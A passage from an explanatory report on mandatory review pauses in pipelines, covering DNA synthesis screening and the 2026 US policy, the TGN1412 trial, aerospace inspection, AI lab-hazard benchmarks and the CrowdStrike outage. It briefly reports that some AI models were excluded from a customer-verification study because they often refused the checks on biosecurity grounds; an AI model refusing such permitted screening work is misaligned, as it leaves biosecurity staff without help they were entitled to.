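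Companies may also go ahead knowing that faults probably remain. Suppose a mask set costs $20 million, a second attempt takes four months, and an extra month of checking costs $2 million and makes a second attempt 20 percentage points less likely. On average, the extra month saves $4 million in masks and 0.8 months of delay. This leaves the company $2 million better off but 0.2 months later, so the extra checking is worthwhile only if a month's delay costs less than $10 million. A month's delay to a chip that sells well may cost more than that.

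The pause can be shorter when a mistake would cost less. Universities and small companies often put their designs on a shared mask set and split the price, so a student's test chip doesn't need the same sign-off as a new phone processor.

### Software builds

A build turns source code into a program that a computer can run. If the result is bad, the developer deletes it and builds again. Suppose 1 change in 10 is faulty and a wasted build costs $1 of computing time. Under Deming's rule, a check before the build is worth at most 10 cents, which pays for about seven seconds of a reviewer's time at $54 an hour.

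Pausing here also deprives the reviewer of evidence. The build rejects badly formed code, and the tests that follow catch many other faults, all with very little effort. It makes more sense to let the software build the program and have a person review it afterwards, with the test results.

The build itself can introduce a fault. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code into its product during the build. Anyone who had reviewed the source code beforehand would have found nothing wrong. A second team can catch such tampering by building the same source on a separate machine and comparing the two programs, but only after the build.

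### Molecules that are dangerous once made

A toxin can poison the person who opens the tube, whereas a faulty chip does nothing until somebody switches it on. A virus can also spread, so destroying the original sample may not undo the mistake. This is why, in the worked example, the synthesis gate became the most valuable when the loss from a faulty item at synthesis rose to $5 million.

The danger became a policy question in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, a US government advisory board recommended focusing on the point where people order synthetic DNA and suppliers deliver it (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). That same year, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier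 that had not properly vetted the buyer.

Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies, so the supplier usually controls the gate. It had no part in the design and doesn't need the experiment to succeed, which makes it a more independent reviewer than a colleague, though it still has a financial interest in making the sale.

### From order to delivery

Screening starts with the customer. When someone opens an account, the supplier compares their name with watchlists and checks their institution, email domain and stated research purpose.

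Once an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins. The industry calls a match a sequence of concern. If there is no match, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise, it holds the order while staff look into it. The order may be legitimate, since researchers need pathogen genes to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests.

Staff then try to find out whether the customer has a legitimate need for the sequence. They search publications, patents and institutional records for related work, and they may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. After that they ship the order, refuse it or request more documents. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large suppliers, follow a shared protocol. Under it, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, they supply genes from regulated pathogens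 only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research.

Someone other than the buyer may use the DNA. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, therefore recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer. This is especially important when an automated laboratory places the order for a client. The supplier may know the laboratory well as a customer with a clean record but have never heard of the client, who chose the goal.

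### How many orders are flagged, and at what cost

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports the best figures on matches. The study tested SecureDNA, a screening system, on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers.

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| Match also found in unregulated sequences, so not flagged | 2.6% |
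| Match to a common laboratory sequence | 0.45% |
| Match to a controlled organism or a human virus | 0.85% |

Most of the 0.85% was probably harmless too. About half of it came from unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several suppliers had asked to hear about. Another 0.13% of all sequences matched benign genes from regulated microbes. The remainder was about 0.26% of all sequences, or 26 in 10,000.

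These are shares of sequences, and one order can contain many. If matches were spread at random, 16% of orders with 20 sequences would include at least one from the 0.85%. The true share is probably lower, because matches likely cluster in orders from laboratories that study pathogens.

The customer check costs far more than the software. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite these estimates for gene-length DNA:

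| | Comparing the sequence | Checking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Per flagged order | £0.53 | £73 |

If the whole cost of checking customers came from flagged orders, these figures would imply that suppliers flag about 1.3% of orders. This is only a rough cross-check, because the two rows come from different publications.

Together, the two checks cost £1.05 per order. If stopping one harmful order prevented £1 billion of damage on average, screening would pay for itself if it stopped one order in about 950 million. Nobody knows how many harmful orders there are, or how many would lead to an attack, but the required rate is so low that the price of the checks is a weak argument against screening as a whole. The price matters more to an individual supplier, which pays for the checks while its competitors may not. The supplier also gets almost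 none of the benefit of preventing an attack.

Staff spend hours on each flagged order, which also causes delay. If 1 order in 100 is flagged and waits a full day, the average delay across all orders is only about 14 minutes. But the same laboratories will wait repeatedly, including those that develop vaccines against dangerous pathogens. Suppliers could shorten these waits by approving a laboratory in advance for a named set of sequences.

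AI can speed up the search for information about customers. Acelas and colleagues, whose cost figures appear in an earlier section, compared AI models with two human experts on 41 customer profiles. Screeners had to confirm each customer's employer, institution type and email domain, check sanctions lists, and find related research. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to raise a flag in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the experts. The models averaged under two minutes per profile. The experts had about half an hour, and their answers after five minutes were mostly incomplete.

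All the profiles belonged to real researchers, so these percentages do not measure how often a model or an expert would catch a dangerous customer posing as one. The test also left the decision to ship or refuse to a person and did not score that decision. The study excluded some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused to do the checks on biosecurity grounds.

### Screening and AI-designed proteins

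Sequence comparison works best on known pathogens and toxins, but AI can design proteins that don't exist in nature. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that screening software often failed to flag dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned versions that the team judged most likely to work.

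The update improved the gate, but design tools will keep changing, so developers will have to test and repair the software repeatedly. If the software falls behind, limits on design tools would give some protection. So would the customer check, which does not depend on recognising the sequence. But the most thorough customer checks currently usually begin only after the software has flagged something.

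### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, these researchers will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same rule covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

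To be approved, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will work with the Department of Agriculture to publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

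NIST, the government's measurement and standards laboratory, has the largest job. It will write the standards, verify the screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers, testing them as an attacker would. This is a version of planting faults, and it is particularly useful here because a reviewer may go an entire career without seeing a malicious order.

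The government is introducing the requirements in stages over 340 days, which puts the last of them at about 11 October 2027. A 2024 federal framework had already told grantees to buy only from suppliers that screened, although *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on coverage in *Science*, describes the new purchasing rule as the first of its kind. The 2024 framework was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the replacement arrived 15 months late.

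The bigger change is in who verifies the screening.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that screening works | Mainly the supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screener and tests suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
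| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

The rule for benchtop machines creates a mandatory pause, although the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has to verify.

Grantees who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

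### Objections and replies

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate in *A risk-based framework*, about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A person planning an attack is also unlikely to depend on a federal grant, so the policy can stop them only indirectly, if suppliers that need federally funded customers decide to screen everyone.

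Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will screen all orders, 王 reports. Running one system for all customers may be simpler for a supplier than sorting them by funding. But the policy only encourages screening all orders, with no means of enforcement, and NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Screening rules also have a large world market to cover. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins argue that US rules can reach many of these suppliers anyway, because US buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers want to keep those customers.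 They think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. A rule limited to federal grantees would reach fewer orders.

Esvelt's other main concern is that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from several suppliers. The policy does not require screening below 50 nucleotides, and lowering that threshold would help only up to a point. Short fragments contain less information than genes, so it is harder to tell what they are for, and they are so cheap that a £73 customer check could cost more than the order.

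*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the fragments together. Software would check how much of a gene or genome they cover, within one order or across several, and whether the customer seems to intend to join them. The team includes staff from Microsoft and from Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier. To apply the method across companies, suppliers would have to share some information about orders, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy. The second stage of the 2024 framework, planned for October 2026, also included a requirement to detect fragments that could be assembled.

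The policy's rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, warns that people could misuse the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it. The problem should shrink as laboratories replace old machines, though that could take years. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening.

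Money is another weakness. NIST has to carry out its new duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, worries that it has a lot to do in very little time. If NIST can't verify enough screeners by October 2027, the government will have to delay the rule or leave grantees with few approved suppliers. A separate bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work in this area from 2026 to 2030, according to the copy of the introduced text on congress.wiki, but Congress would still have to include the money in a spending law. Esvelt also expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers, whose queues can already last weeks.

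Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gronvall agrees that screening is necessary but considers it one measure among many, since people can modify dangerous organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, beginning with contract research companies, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA).

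Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 suggest how far screening still has to go. It wants more than 80% of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that technical changes could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they would shift their effort elsewhere.

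### Bills in Congress and the EU's proposal

Two bills in Congress could extend mandatory screening beyond federally funded research. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is also bipartisan.

NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers. Under it, the Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder to reverse than the November policy, which a later president could revise without Congress.

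Neither bill has become law. If either has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support from the companies it would regulate. In June 2026, leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI helped to organise the letter.

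Large suppliers support mandatory screening partly out of self-interest. Most already pay for screening, so a law would impose the same cost on cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could favour big companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. They recommend clear public standards and a larger market for independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

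The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would make screening mandatory for all businesses that sell or manufacture synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, whoever their customers are. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

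In the meantime, operators can set up the pause themselves. If the pipeline buys DNA, the operator can choose a supplier that screens every order and tell the supplier who set the pipeline's goal. If the pipeline makes its own DNA, the operator can require approval from an outside screener before synthesis starts. A refusal should go to a named person before the software can submit a revised sequence.

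## Pausing before the first test

The first test is often the first time a fault can cause harm. It also gives the first real evidence of how the product behaves, which earlier reviewers had to predict.

A pipeline needs a pause both before and after its first test. A reviewer first checks the set-up and gives permission to run. The pipeline then stops after the first result and doesn't run again until someone has read what happened. Without the second pause, it can repeat a fault many times before anyone notices.

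### Hold points and witness points

Factories and construction companies write stops like these into their inspection plans. At a hold point, work must stop until an inspector allows it to continue. At a witness point, the contractor tells the inspector when a step will happen and, under the usual terms, may go ahead if the inspector doesn't come. The pressure test on a new boiler might be a hold point, and a routine weld might be a witness point.

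Hold points have legal force in the US nuclear industry. Under Criterion X of *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, work "shall not proceed" past a mandatory hold point without the consent of the licence applicant's chosen representative. Inspectors must not have done the work they inspect. Criterion X doesn't list which steps need a hold point, but the plant's documents must specify each hold point.

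Other criteria in the appendix address ways a hold point could fail. Quality staff must be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to put safety first. Before a test, they must confirm that its prerequisites are met and that suitable instruments are in use. Afterwards, someone must record and evaluate the results. Stamps, tags or labels show which items have passed, so nobody skips an inspection by accident. An automated laboratory could do the same by programming its robots to reject any plate without a release record.

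Under a similar rule from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, work "should not" proceed past a hold point. A person can interpret that phrase sensibly, but a program needs an explicit instruction on whether to stop.

A witness point is enough when the first test can do little damage and is easy to repeat, but a dangerous test needs a hold point.

### First article inspection

Under the aerospace standard AS9102, a factory that starts making a new part inspects an early example against the whole design. The industry group responsible for the standard says this first article inspection is meant to show that the production process can make parts that meet the design requirements (IAQG, 2019).

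Engineers number every requirement on the drawing and record a result for each. Boeing tells its suppliers to decide what evidence they will provide for each requirement, including those for materials, processes and finishes. Ferris (2022) explains in *Flight Worthy* that measurements must be as precise as the tolerance, and that the plan must account for the version of any software in the part. If inspectors find a fault, the factory corrects it and repeats all or part of the inspection until no faults remain.

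Inspecting the first part can reveal a wrong dimension in the machine's program, which would spoil every part made with it. The inspection doesn't prove that later parts will be good, because tools wear out and materials vary. Ferris, who helped write the latest revision of AS9102, lists lower costs and fewer undetected faults among its benefits but gives no figures.

A pass is valid only while the process stays the same. Sonaca's *Standard FAI Guidelines* (2024), which an aircraft parts manufacturer wrote for its suppliers, reproduces the list of changes that force a full or partial repeat:

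- a design change that affects the part's fit, form or function
- a new source, process, inspection method, location, tool or material that could affect them
- a change to the program that controls the machine
- a natural or man-made event that may have harmed the process
- a correction to a fault that an earlier inspection found
- a gap of two years in production

A partial repeat covers only the affected characteristics, so drilling one hole in a new place doesn't require measuring the whole part again. The latest revision requires a team from several disciplines to decide whether a change invalidates the earlier inspection. Boeing also wants a record of who authorised the change.

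*EN 9102:2024* (2024), the European edition of the standard, normally excludes prototypes that are not part of the first production run. A discovery loop makes almost only prototypes, so it would rarely have to follow the standard. The list of changes is still useful to such a loop, because each item is a reason to distrust an earlier result.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate T cells, a type of white blood cell. After animal tests, the company TeGenero hired Parexel, a contract research organisation, to run the first trial in people. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who later treated the volunteers, described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

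On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men came to Parexel's unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a saltwater placebo. Staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m., and each took three to six minutes. The last of the six received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007).

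The earliest symptoms came 50 minutes after a dose. Five men developed severe headaches, and each of the six had lower back pain within 95 minutes of his infusion. Their blood pressure fell about four hours after the dose. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The drug had caused a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases a flood of inflammatory signals.

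All six survived. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16, and patches of tissue died on one man's fingers and toes. Regulators found no contamination and no error in how the drug was made or given.

The trial had a strict mandatory pause, but it came too late, after everyone in a group had received the infusion. TeGenero planned to test four doses, rising from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, each on a new group of eight people. Staff had to observe each group for at least 14 days, and a safety board had to approve the next dose. Within a group, everyone would receive the infusion on the same morning. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger these infusions "for practical reasons".

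The medical assessor at Britain's medicines regulator and the ethics committee reviewed the trial separately, and neither questioned the interval between volunteers. The committee had a letter on TeGenero's notepaper that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not completely excluded. A second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer asks how long a reaction would take to appear.

TeGenero had some information about timing from monkeys, in which two inflammatory signals had peaked two hours after the first dose, although the animals had not suffered a cytokine storm. In the volunteers, the median level of another signal, TNF-α, rose more than 600-fold within an hour. A fast blood test could have raised the alarm, but the samples went to an off-site laboratory and the results didn't reach the doctors in time. The Royal Statistical Society therefore wants trial plans to state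 when results will reach the investigators, as well as when staff take the samples.

### How many people a pause would have spared

Ten minutes was too short a wait to reveal a reaction that took at least 50. Even if the first man had felt ill at 8:50, four others would already have received the drug or been starting their infusions, so only the last man could have escaped.

A two-hour wait after the first dose would have been long enough for symptoms to appear, whichever of the six men had gone first, but staff might have dismissed a headache and a sore back. A five-hour wait would have given them clearer evidence, since every man's blood pressure had fallen within 280 minutes. If staff had then stopped the trial, one man would have been injured instead of six.

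It would have spared that many people because the drug harmed everyone who took it. The next table shows the average number of people injured out of six, assuming that each has the same independent chance of a reaction, that reactions appear during the wait, and that staff stop dosing after the first reaction.

| Chance that a dose injures someone | No pause | One pause, after the first person | A pause after every person |
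|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

A single early pause is very effective at catching a fault that affects every run, but it will usually miss one that affects 1 run in 10. For example, stopping an automated pipeline after the first run will catch a wrong formula that every run uses, but probably not a valve that sticks occasionally.

The pause also has to follow a real exposure. The TGN1412 trial randomised volunteers in groups of four, with one placebo in each, so the first man had a 1 in 4 chance of getting salt water. If he had, waiting after his infusion would have revealed nothing about the drug.

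More pauses take more time. The Royal Statistical Society considered treating 12 people in six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug and the other on placebo, which requires five waits for each dose level. Treating the same 12 people one at a time, in random order, requires 11 waits but makes it harder to guess who is getting the drug. With five-hour waits, the waiting totals 25 hours for the pairs and 55 for the single sequence. Both are much shorter than the 14 days that TeGenero already planned to wait between groups.

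### One person first

Later in 2006, a British expert group recommended that trials of novel and potentially risky drugs give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop (summarised in CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European Medicines Agency then drafted its *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* (2007). It covered drugs that raised concern because of how they worked, what they acted on or how poorly animals could predict their effects, and gave TGN1412's class of drugs as one example.

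The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, as revised in 2017, applies the idea to early trials more generally. In each new group, one person receives the drug first, and one other may receive a placebo at the same time. Staff observe them and then review all the available data before dosing anyone else in the group. Researchers call this sentinel dosing. Software companies do something similar when they release an update to a small share of users first.

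Sponsors (the organisations responsible for trials) are expected to use sentinel dosing, but the guideline lets them propose another approach if they have a clear scientific reason. The wait depends on the drug and how much researchers know about it. Researchers must stop dosing healthy volunteers after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe but less serious reactions in two people in the same group.

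The guideline also makes it harder to shorten a review than to lengthen one. A sponsor may allow in advance for extra review time between groups if new data warrant it, but shortening the review always requires a formal amendment to the trial plan. A pipeline could similarly let its software extend a pause but not shorten it.

### What counts as a first run in a laboratory

A person can't approve every movement of a robot arm in an automated laboratory, so the laboratory needs a definition of a first run. Four kinds of change should probably make the next run count as a first run. The first runs suggested here are small, so that a failure does little damage and its cause is easier to find.

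| What is new | Example | Suggested first run |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent | A chemical not previously used, or a different grade of a familiar one | One small sample, with nothing else changed |
| Instrument | A replacement heater or a repaired pump | A harmless liquid, then one real sample |
| Protocol | A new order of steps, or new robot code | A dry run, then one real sample |
| Hazard class | The first flammable, toxic, infectious or pressurised material | The smallest useful amount, in containment, with a trained person watching |

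A laboratory could add two triggers from aerospace. It would pause after a flood, power cut or collision, which can change a machine without changing its code, and before running a protocol that nobody has run for two years, because staff may have forgotten the details. A new version of the AI model that writes the protocols should also trigger a pause, since it may make different mistakes.

The wait should depend on when a fault would become visible. For drugs, the Royal Statistical Society recommends waiting at least until the concentration in the blood, or the drug's effect, is expected to peak. A chemist could wait until a reaction has released most of its heat, while a biologist might need to wait for the whole incubation. The operator should also check when the result of the first run will be ready, or the software may start the second run before anyone has it.

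Running the first test slowly can help too. The TGN1412 infusions were over within six minutes, long before the first symptoms. The European guideline suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a rapid injection because staff can stop it partway. Adding a reactive chemical drop by drop also lets a laboratory stop partway.

### How well AI systems recognise laboratory hazards

An operator might let an AI model decide which runs are risky enough to need a pause. LabSafety Bench, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tested 19 models on identifying hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios. None scored above 70%, although some did considerably better on multiple-choice questions about safety. The test predates today's strongest models, which may well do better.

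*Labference* (2026) reports that LABSHIELD, another recent benchmark, tests hazard recognition and safe planning with questions about scenes from several viewpoints, and that no robot carries out the plan. A model could therefore pass by naming a hazard that its robot would then mishandle.

*Labference* tests how robots choose and carry out laboratory operations, but not whether they notice hazards. In one task, a robot must reach a target load by adding weights to a balance. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, because it sometimes dropped things. Some other systems successfully moved the wrong weight. With only ten trials, the GPT-controlled system's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

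Dropping a small weight is harmless, but the same kind of failure can be dangerous elsewhere. *Labference* gives the example of loading two equally heavy tubes into opposite slots of a centrifuge. If the first tube lands in the wrong slot and the robot still follows its original plan for the second, the centrifuge will be unbalanced and could shake violently or break. The gate should check where the tubes are before the centrifuge starts to spin, for example with a camera, instead of relying on the robot's list of completed commands.

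Until models are more reliable, simple records are a better trigger for pauses than a model's judgement. Software can check whether a reagent is on the approved list, or whether this instrument has run this protocol before, without understanding the chemistry. An AI model can still request extra pauses, but it should not be able to cancel one triggered by the records, because any hazard it failed to recognise would then not cause a pause.

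### When every run is new

The obvious objection is that a discovery loop exists to try new things. If each of the 480 plates in Ginkgo's GPT-5 loop were a first run, and the laboratory waited out a 20-hour incubation before starting the next, the incubations alone would take 400 days, which is too long for a six-month project.

But adding a little more of a familiar salt is a much smaller change than introducing an unfamiliar solvent. Waiting for one plate at the start of each of the six rounds would have taken only five days in total, and the wait may be unnecessary when a round's mixtures are similar to those in earlier rounds.

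Drug trials already grade novelty in this way. Under the European guideline, the trial plan sets a maximum exposure, the largest permitted increase between groups and the criteria for changing a dose. Researchers can make changes within those limits as results come in, while anything outside them needs a formal amendment. A laboratory could set similar limits for a whole campaign and use three levels of control:

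| Type of run | Control |
|---|---|
| Close to conditions that the laboratory has already run safely | No pause |
| Within approved limits, but near an edge or in a new combination | One sample first, with a stop until software or a person has read the result |
| Outside approved limits | A person's permission, then one sample first |

The middle level matters because danger does not always rise steadily. The guideline suggests that sentinel dosing may need to continue, or start again, where a small increase in dose has a large effect or where exposure approaches its maximum. Similarly, a chemical reaction that is easy to cool at 40°C may produce heat faster than the equipment can remove it at 60°C, even if both temperatures are within the heater's limits.

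Separate limits for each ingredient are not enough, because two safe ingredients can be dangerous together. A laboratory might approve both bleach and acid, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. Twenty reagents form 190 possible pairs, few enough for a chemist to check once in advance. They also form 1,140 groups of three, so software would probably have to screen those and refer the doubtful ones to a person.

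The software should measure how much a run differs from the conditions that people approved or tested, not from the previous run. Otherwise, a loop could move far from those conditions in small steps. Ten successive increases of 5% raise a quantity by 63%, even though no single step looks unusual.

Under these rules, most of Ginkgo's plates could have gone ahead without a pause. The fourth round would have needed a first run, because the team had just changed the materials and GPT-5's tools. The plate that GPT-5 overfilled would have needed a person's permission if the approved limits had covered the total volume in each well. A first run would probably have missed the unit-conversion error in the plate that contained only glucose and ribose, because the error affected only that plate.

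## Pausing before a software release reaches everyone

A software company can install an update on a small share of the machines, watch them, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. This staged rollout resembles sentinel dosing in drug trials, except that software usually monitors the machines and the first group may contain thousands of them.

### How a staged rollout works

The company first sends the new version to a small share of machines, called the canary, while the rest keep the old one. The rollout then pauses for a set period, known as the bake time, while the machines report crashes, errors and response times.

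Next, software compares the canary group with the machines on the old version. Because both groups run at the same time, a network failure or a busy afternoon affects them equally and doesn't make the update look worse. If the results stay within limits the company set beforehand, the software releases the update to a larger group, then pauses and compares again. Otherwise it restores the old version, which is called a rollback.

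The pause is mandatory only if the rollout cannot continue without a good result. A crashed machine may be unable to send a report, so the software has to treat a missing report as a bad sign. If it only counts error messages, the worst faults could go undetected.

### How many machines the first stage needs

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all machines. The chance that none of the n machines in the first stage shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be 5% or less:

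(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n has to be at least about 3/p. The first stage therefore needs about 3,000 machines to reveal a fault that affects 1 in 1,000.

In the following example, a company has a million machines, puts 10,000 of them in the first stage of a release and waits 24 hours before the next stage. Machines crash only because of faults in the release.

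| Fault | Failures if everyone gets the update at once | Average failures in the first stage | Chance that the first stage reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes every machine immediately | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Crashes 1 machine in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Crashes 1 machine in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Crashes 1 machine in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Crashes every machine after ten days | 1,000,000 | 0 during the pause | 0% |

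Missing the rarest fault may not matter if it means ten people have to restart a phone app, but it matters a great deal if the machines are insulin pumps. The fault in the last row could be a program that slowly fills up a machine's memory. That takes time to appear, so only a longer wait can reveal it, however large the first stage is.

A first stage of 100 machines would limit the damage from the first fault to 100 crashes but have only a 10% chance of revealing the second. Companies can avoid this trade-off by using several stages. Suppose the update goes to 10 machines, then 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and finally all 1 million, and stops at the first stage with a crash. A fault that crashes every machine then hits ten. Any fault that affects between 1 machine in 10 and 1 in 100,000 hits about four on average. If the company waits a day between stages, the rollout takes five days, so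 the fault that appears after ten days still reaches everyone.

The 3/p rule gives only a minimum, because real machines also crash for unrelated reasons, which makes faults harder to see. If 1 machine in 1,000 crashes each day anyway, the first stage of 10,000 will average ten crashes even with a perfect update. An alarm set at 17 crashes would go off for about 3% of sound updates. It would catch a fault that adds ten crashes about 78% of the time, and one that adds a single crash only about 6% of the time.

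### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update had passed its automated check.

CrowdStrike's program, the Falcon sensor, runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. New versions of its code go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new attacks quickly. Microsoft's tests use the rule files that exist on the day of certification, so they don't cover later ones.

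In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse the channels through which programs exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never read the missing value. A stress test also missed the problem. CrowdStrike then released several rules of this type, all with the same wildcard, and they worked.

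On 19 July, one of two new rules checked the 21st field for a specific value. CrowdStrike's validation software compared the file with the faulty definition, found the expected 21 inputs and passed it. When the sensors looked up the 21st value, they read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because those tests all depended on the wildcard or on the wrong definition. The earlier successful releases were also poor evidence, since none had used the 21st input. Under the rules for a first run in a laboratory, the July file would have counted as new.

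CrowdStrike did not stage the release of these rule files. Machines crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, so even a short pause after a first stage would probably have revealed the fault. If the first stage had been 1,000 Windows machines, nearly all would have crashed. A first stage of Mac or Linux machines would not have revealed the fault, because neither system uses the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

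The company had a reason to hurry, because customers are exposed to a new attack until they receive the rule that detects it. But three stages with an hour's wait after each would have delayed the rule by only three hours, and the older rules would have kept working in the meantime.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it. Its build tools now compare the number of inputs with the definition. Staff test every new rule before release, and the tests for each rule type use a specific value in every field. These changes mostly guard against similar mistakes. The company also introduced staged rollout, which limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. New rules go to a canary group and then to increasingly large groups, with a wait after each. Customers can choose when and where to install new rules, and two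 outside security companies are reviewing the sensor's code.

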